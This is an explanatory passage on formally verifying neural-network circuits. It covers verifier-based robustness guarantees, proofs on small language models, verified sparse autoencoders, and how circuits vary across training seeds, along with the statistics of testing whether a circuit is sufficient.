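A search for failures can miss one, however long it runs. Suppose a model computes x + 5·max(0, x − 0.5) and a proposed circuit keeps only the first term, x. A search that tests only 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 would find no difference between them, but at 0.55 they differ by 0.25. A verifier is a program that calculates guaranteed limits on a network's output over a whole range of inputs. It could prove that the difference never exceeds 0.25 for inputs from 0.3 to 0.55.

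Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, used verifiers to find circuits that come with such guarantees. They define two kinds:

- A circuit is **input-robust** if its output stays within δ of the model's for every input in a region Z, with everything outside the circuit fixed at a constant α. The region usually consists of all small changes to a set of given inputs.
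- A circuit is **patching-robust** if its output on each given input stays within δ of the model's when everything outside the circuit takes any values that inputs in Z could produce.

In symbols, where C is the circuit and G is the full network, the conditions are

‖f_C(z | rest = α) − f_G(z)‖ ≤ δ for every z in Z

‖f_C(x | rest = α) − f_G(x)‖ ≤ δ for every α that an input in Z can produce

An ordinary verifier handles one network at a time, so Hadad and colleagues combine the model and a copy of the circuit into a single network with a shared input. The verifier then bounds the difference between the two outputs. This bound can be tighter than one based on the separate output ranges, because both outputs come from the same input. In the example above, the model's output ranges from 0.3 to 0.8 and the circuit's from 0.3 to 0.55. From these ranges alone, the best bound on the difference would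 be 0.5, although the real maximum is 0.25.

For patching-robustness, the full network processes an input z from the region, while the copy processes the given input x. Outside the circuit, the full network's activations replace the copy's.

The algorithm finds a circuit by starting with the whole network and removing one component at a time, as long as the condition still holds. The ordinary version checks the condition only on sampled inputs, while the proven version calls the verifier at every step. The experiments used image classifiers for small photographs (CIFAR-10), handwritten digits (MNIST), traffic signs (GTSRB) and an aircraft taxiing task (TaxiNet), but no language models. The table gives the results for input-robustness.

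| Data | Ordinary circuits that were robust | Average size, ordinary and proven | Average time, ordinary and proven |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 46.5% | 16.5 and 19.2 | 0.23 s and 2,971 s |
| MNIST | 19.2% | 12.6 and 15.8 | 0.31 s and 612 s |
| GTSRB | 27.6% | 28.9 and 29.6 | 0.11 s and 991 s |
| TaxiNet | 9.5% | 5.8 and 6.8 | 0.01 s and 180 s |

All the proven circuits are robust by construction. The experiment shows that they need only a few more components than the ordinary circuits, so most of the ordinary circuits were close to robust. Between 38% and 58% of the circuits found with zero ablation passed the test for patching-robustness, as did between 33% and 63% of those found with mean ablation. Proving robustness is slow, however, and took about 50 minutes per circuit on CIFAR-10 even with a small network.

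Removing components one at a time can also leave useless ones behind. For example, a circuit might have three parts that compute x₂, x₁ and x₁, where each x is 0 or 1. The output is 1 if an odd number of parts are 1, so the two copies of x₁ cancel and the output is always x₂. Removing either copy breaks the circuit, but removing both leaves it correct. Hadad and colleagues prove that the algorithm avoids this problem if adding components can never make a faithful circuit unfaithful. That condition holds if faithfulness requires both kinds of robustness, the patching region contains the input region, and every mixture of achievable activations is also achievable.

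### How close proofs come to language models

*Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) notes that proof-based methods for circuits still work only on small models, because verification is hard to scale to modern transformers. Recent work on language models proves narrower claims or changes the model first.

In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani (2026) verified a circuit that chooses between a single and a double closing quotation mark in a model the size of GPT-2 small. The circuit has three connections and gives the right answer on all 1,280 prompts in a fixed set. To make the proof possible, Somani trained a model with a simpler form of attention, removed its normalisation and replaced an attention head with a short program, so the result applies to a model built for verification, not to GPT-2 itself. For a very similar task with brackets, an exact circuit needed all 144 heads.

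Somani also proved that small enough changes to the final residual stream cannot change the answer. If no entry changes by more than ε, the right answer y loses at most ε‖u_y − u_t‖₁ of its lead in score over a wrong answer t, so y stays ahead if its lead was larger than that. Here u_y and u_t are the unembedding vectors of the two answers, and ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries. The largest ε that the proof allows varied by prompt, and the lowest was 0.015. Because these changes are made after the circuit has run, the proof does not cover perturbations at earlier layers.

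Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, worked with unmodified language models, but verified sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and similar replacements for single layers instead of circuits. They used an attack to find an actual error, which gives a lower bound on the worst error, and a proof to establish an upper bound that no error in the region can exceed. In GPT-2, both bounds rose in later layers, which shows that the replacements are less accurate there and that the rise is not just due to a looser upper bound.

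Ladner and Althoff could not follow a region of inputs through the whole model, so they built the region for each layer from the activations that paraphrases of a sentence produced there. Retraining the layer-6 SAE with the verifier in the loop cut the proven upper limit on the SAE's error by about 90%. Even then, they could guarantee a place in the top 20 for only two or three of the SAE's 20 most active directions.

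Two other methods guarantee different properties. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) certifies statements about attention, such as which tokens receive the most, over a bounded set of perturbations. *Certified Circuits* (2026) guarantees that the circuit a discovery method finds is stable for a stated threat model and dataset, though a stable circuit could still leave out something the model uses.

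### Equally accurate models with different circuits

A circuit that passes a test in one model may not exist in another copy of that model. In *The price of knowing how a network computes*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest set of attention heads that carries the answer to the indirect-object task. At the last token, they replaced the heads' outputs with those from a prompt with a different answer, and counted how often the model switched to that answer. They called a set sufficient if the model switched more than 90% of the time.

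GPT-2 small needed three heads, while five models with the same architecture but different random seeds needed two each. All six were at least 98.9% accurate. The number of heads varied more across ten training runs of Pythia-160M, which were 91% to 99% accurate. Two runs needed one head, four needed two, and three needed at least three. In the remaining run, the smallest set found had five heads.

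The circuit can also change during training. In one run, accuracy stayed between 94% and 100% from step 20,000 onwards, while the smallest set found changed size twelve times between successive checkpoints.

Small samples make claims of sufficiency unreliable near the threshold. When the true success rate was half a percentage point too low, a test on 100 prompts misclassified the set as sufficient 38% of the time, and a test on 2,000 prompts still did so 16% of the time. The 38% is about what sampling error alone would produce, since a set with a true rate of 89.5% succeeds on at least 91 of 100 prompts about 39% of the time.

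The number of tests needed grows with the inverse square of the distance from the threshold. For a 5% risk of error, the minimum is on average

log(20) / D

where D is the KL divergence between the outcomes expected at the true success rate and those expected at the threshold. With a threshold of 90%, a set that succeeds 95% of the time needs at least about 180 tests. One that succeeds 90.5% of the time needs about 21,000.

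He, Wu and colleagues propose a procedure that keeps testing until the evidence is strong enough. In seven chat models with up to 7.6 billion parameters, it certified 220 of 223 claims that a small set of heads was sufficient, using 32 to about 45,000 tests per claim. The certificates concern average success rates, so a set of heads certified at 90% could still fail on every prompt that mentions a kiss, if such prompts are rare enough.

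### When a failure counts against the circuit

A failure counts most against a circuit when the prompt is ordinary, the ablation resembles those used to find the circuit, and the error is in the behavior the circuit is supposed to explain. The failures on the matched indirect-object prompts meet all three conditions, so they show that the published circuit is incomplete, though not by how much. An experimenter can look for the missing parts by restoring the components outside the circuit to their clean values one at a time. If restoring one head makes the circuit choose "Stephen" again, that head probably belongs in the circuit.

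A circuit's failure is harder to interpret when the ablation itself supplies the wrong answer. The predictions of "them" show that components outside the circuit can influence the output when they carry content from another prompt, but not that they affect the choice of name in a normal run. Repeating the test with several kinds of corrupted prompt would separate failures of the circuit from the effects of one unusual replacement.

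An ablation can also inflate a circuit's score, as it did when both names were repeated. Although the high score is an artefact of the test, the circuit's mismatch with the model on those prompts is real. This mismatch refutes the claim that the circuit explains such prompts, but it does not affect the claim about the original prompts.

When a verifier tests a circuit, only a concrete counterexample refutes it. In one of Somani's small models, the verifier returned "unknown" for 64 of 128 inputs on each task, yet no wrong decision turned up. After Somani removed the normalisation and retrained the model, the proof succeeded. Even a concrete counterexample may be an off-distribution activation or an image that no camera would produce. Testing over a broad region therefore makes a successful proof more convincing, but a failed proof is less convincing until someone finds a realistic input with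 the same fault.
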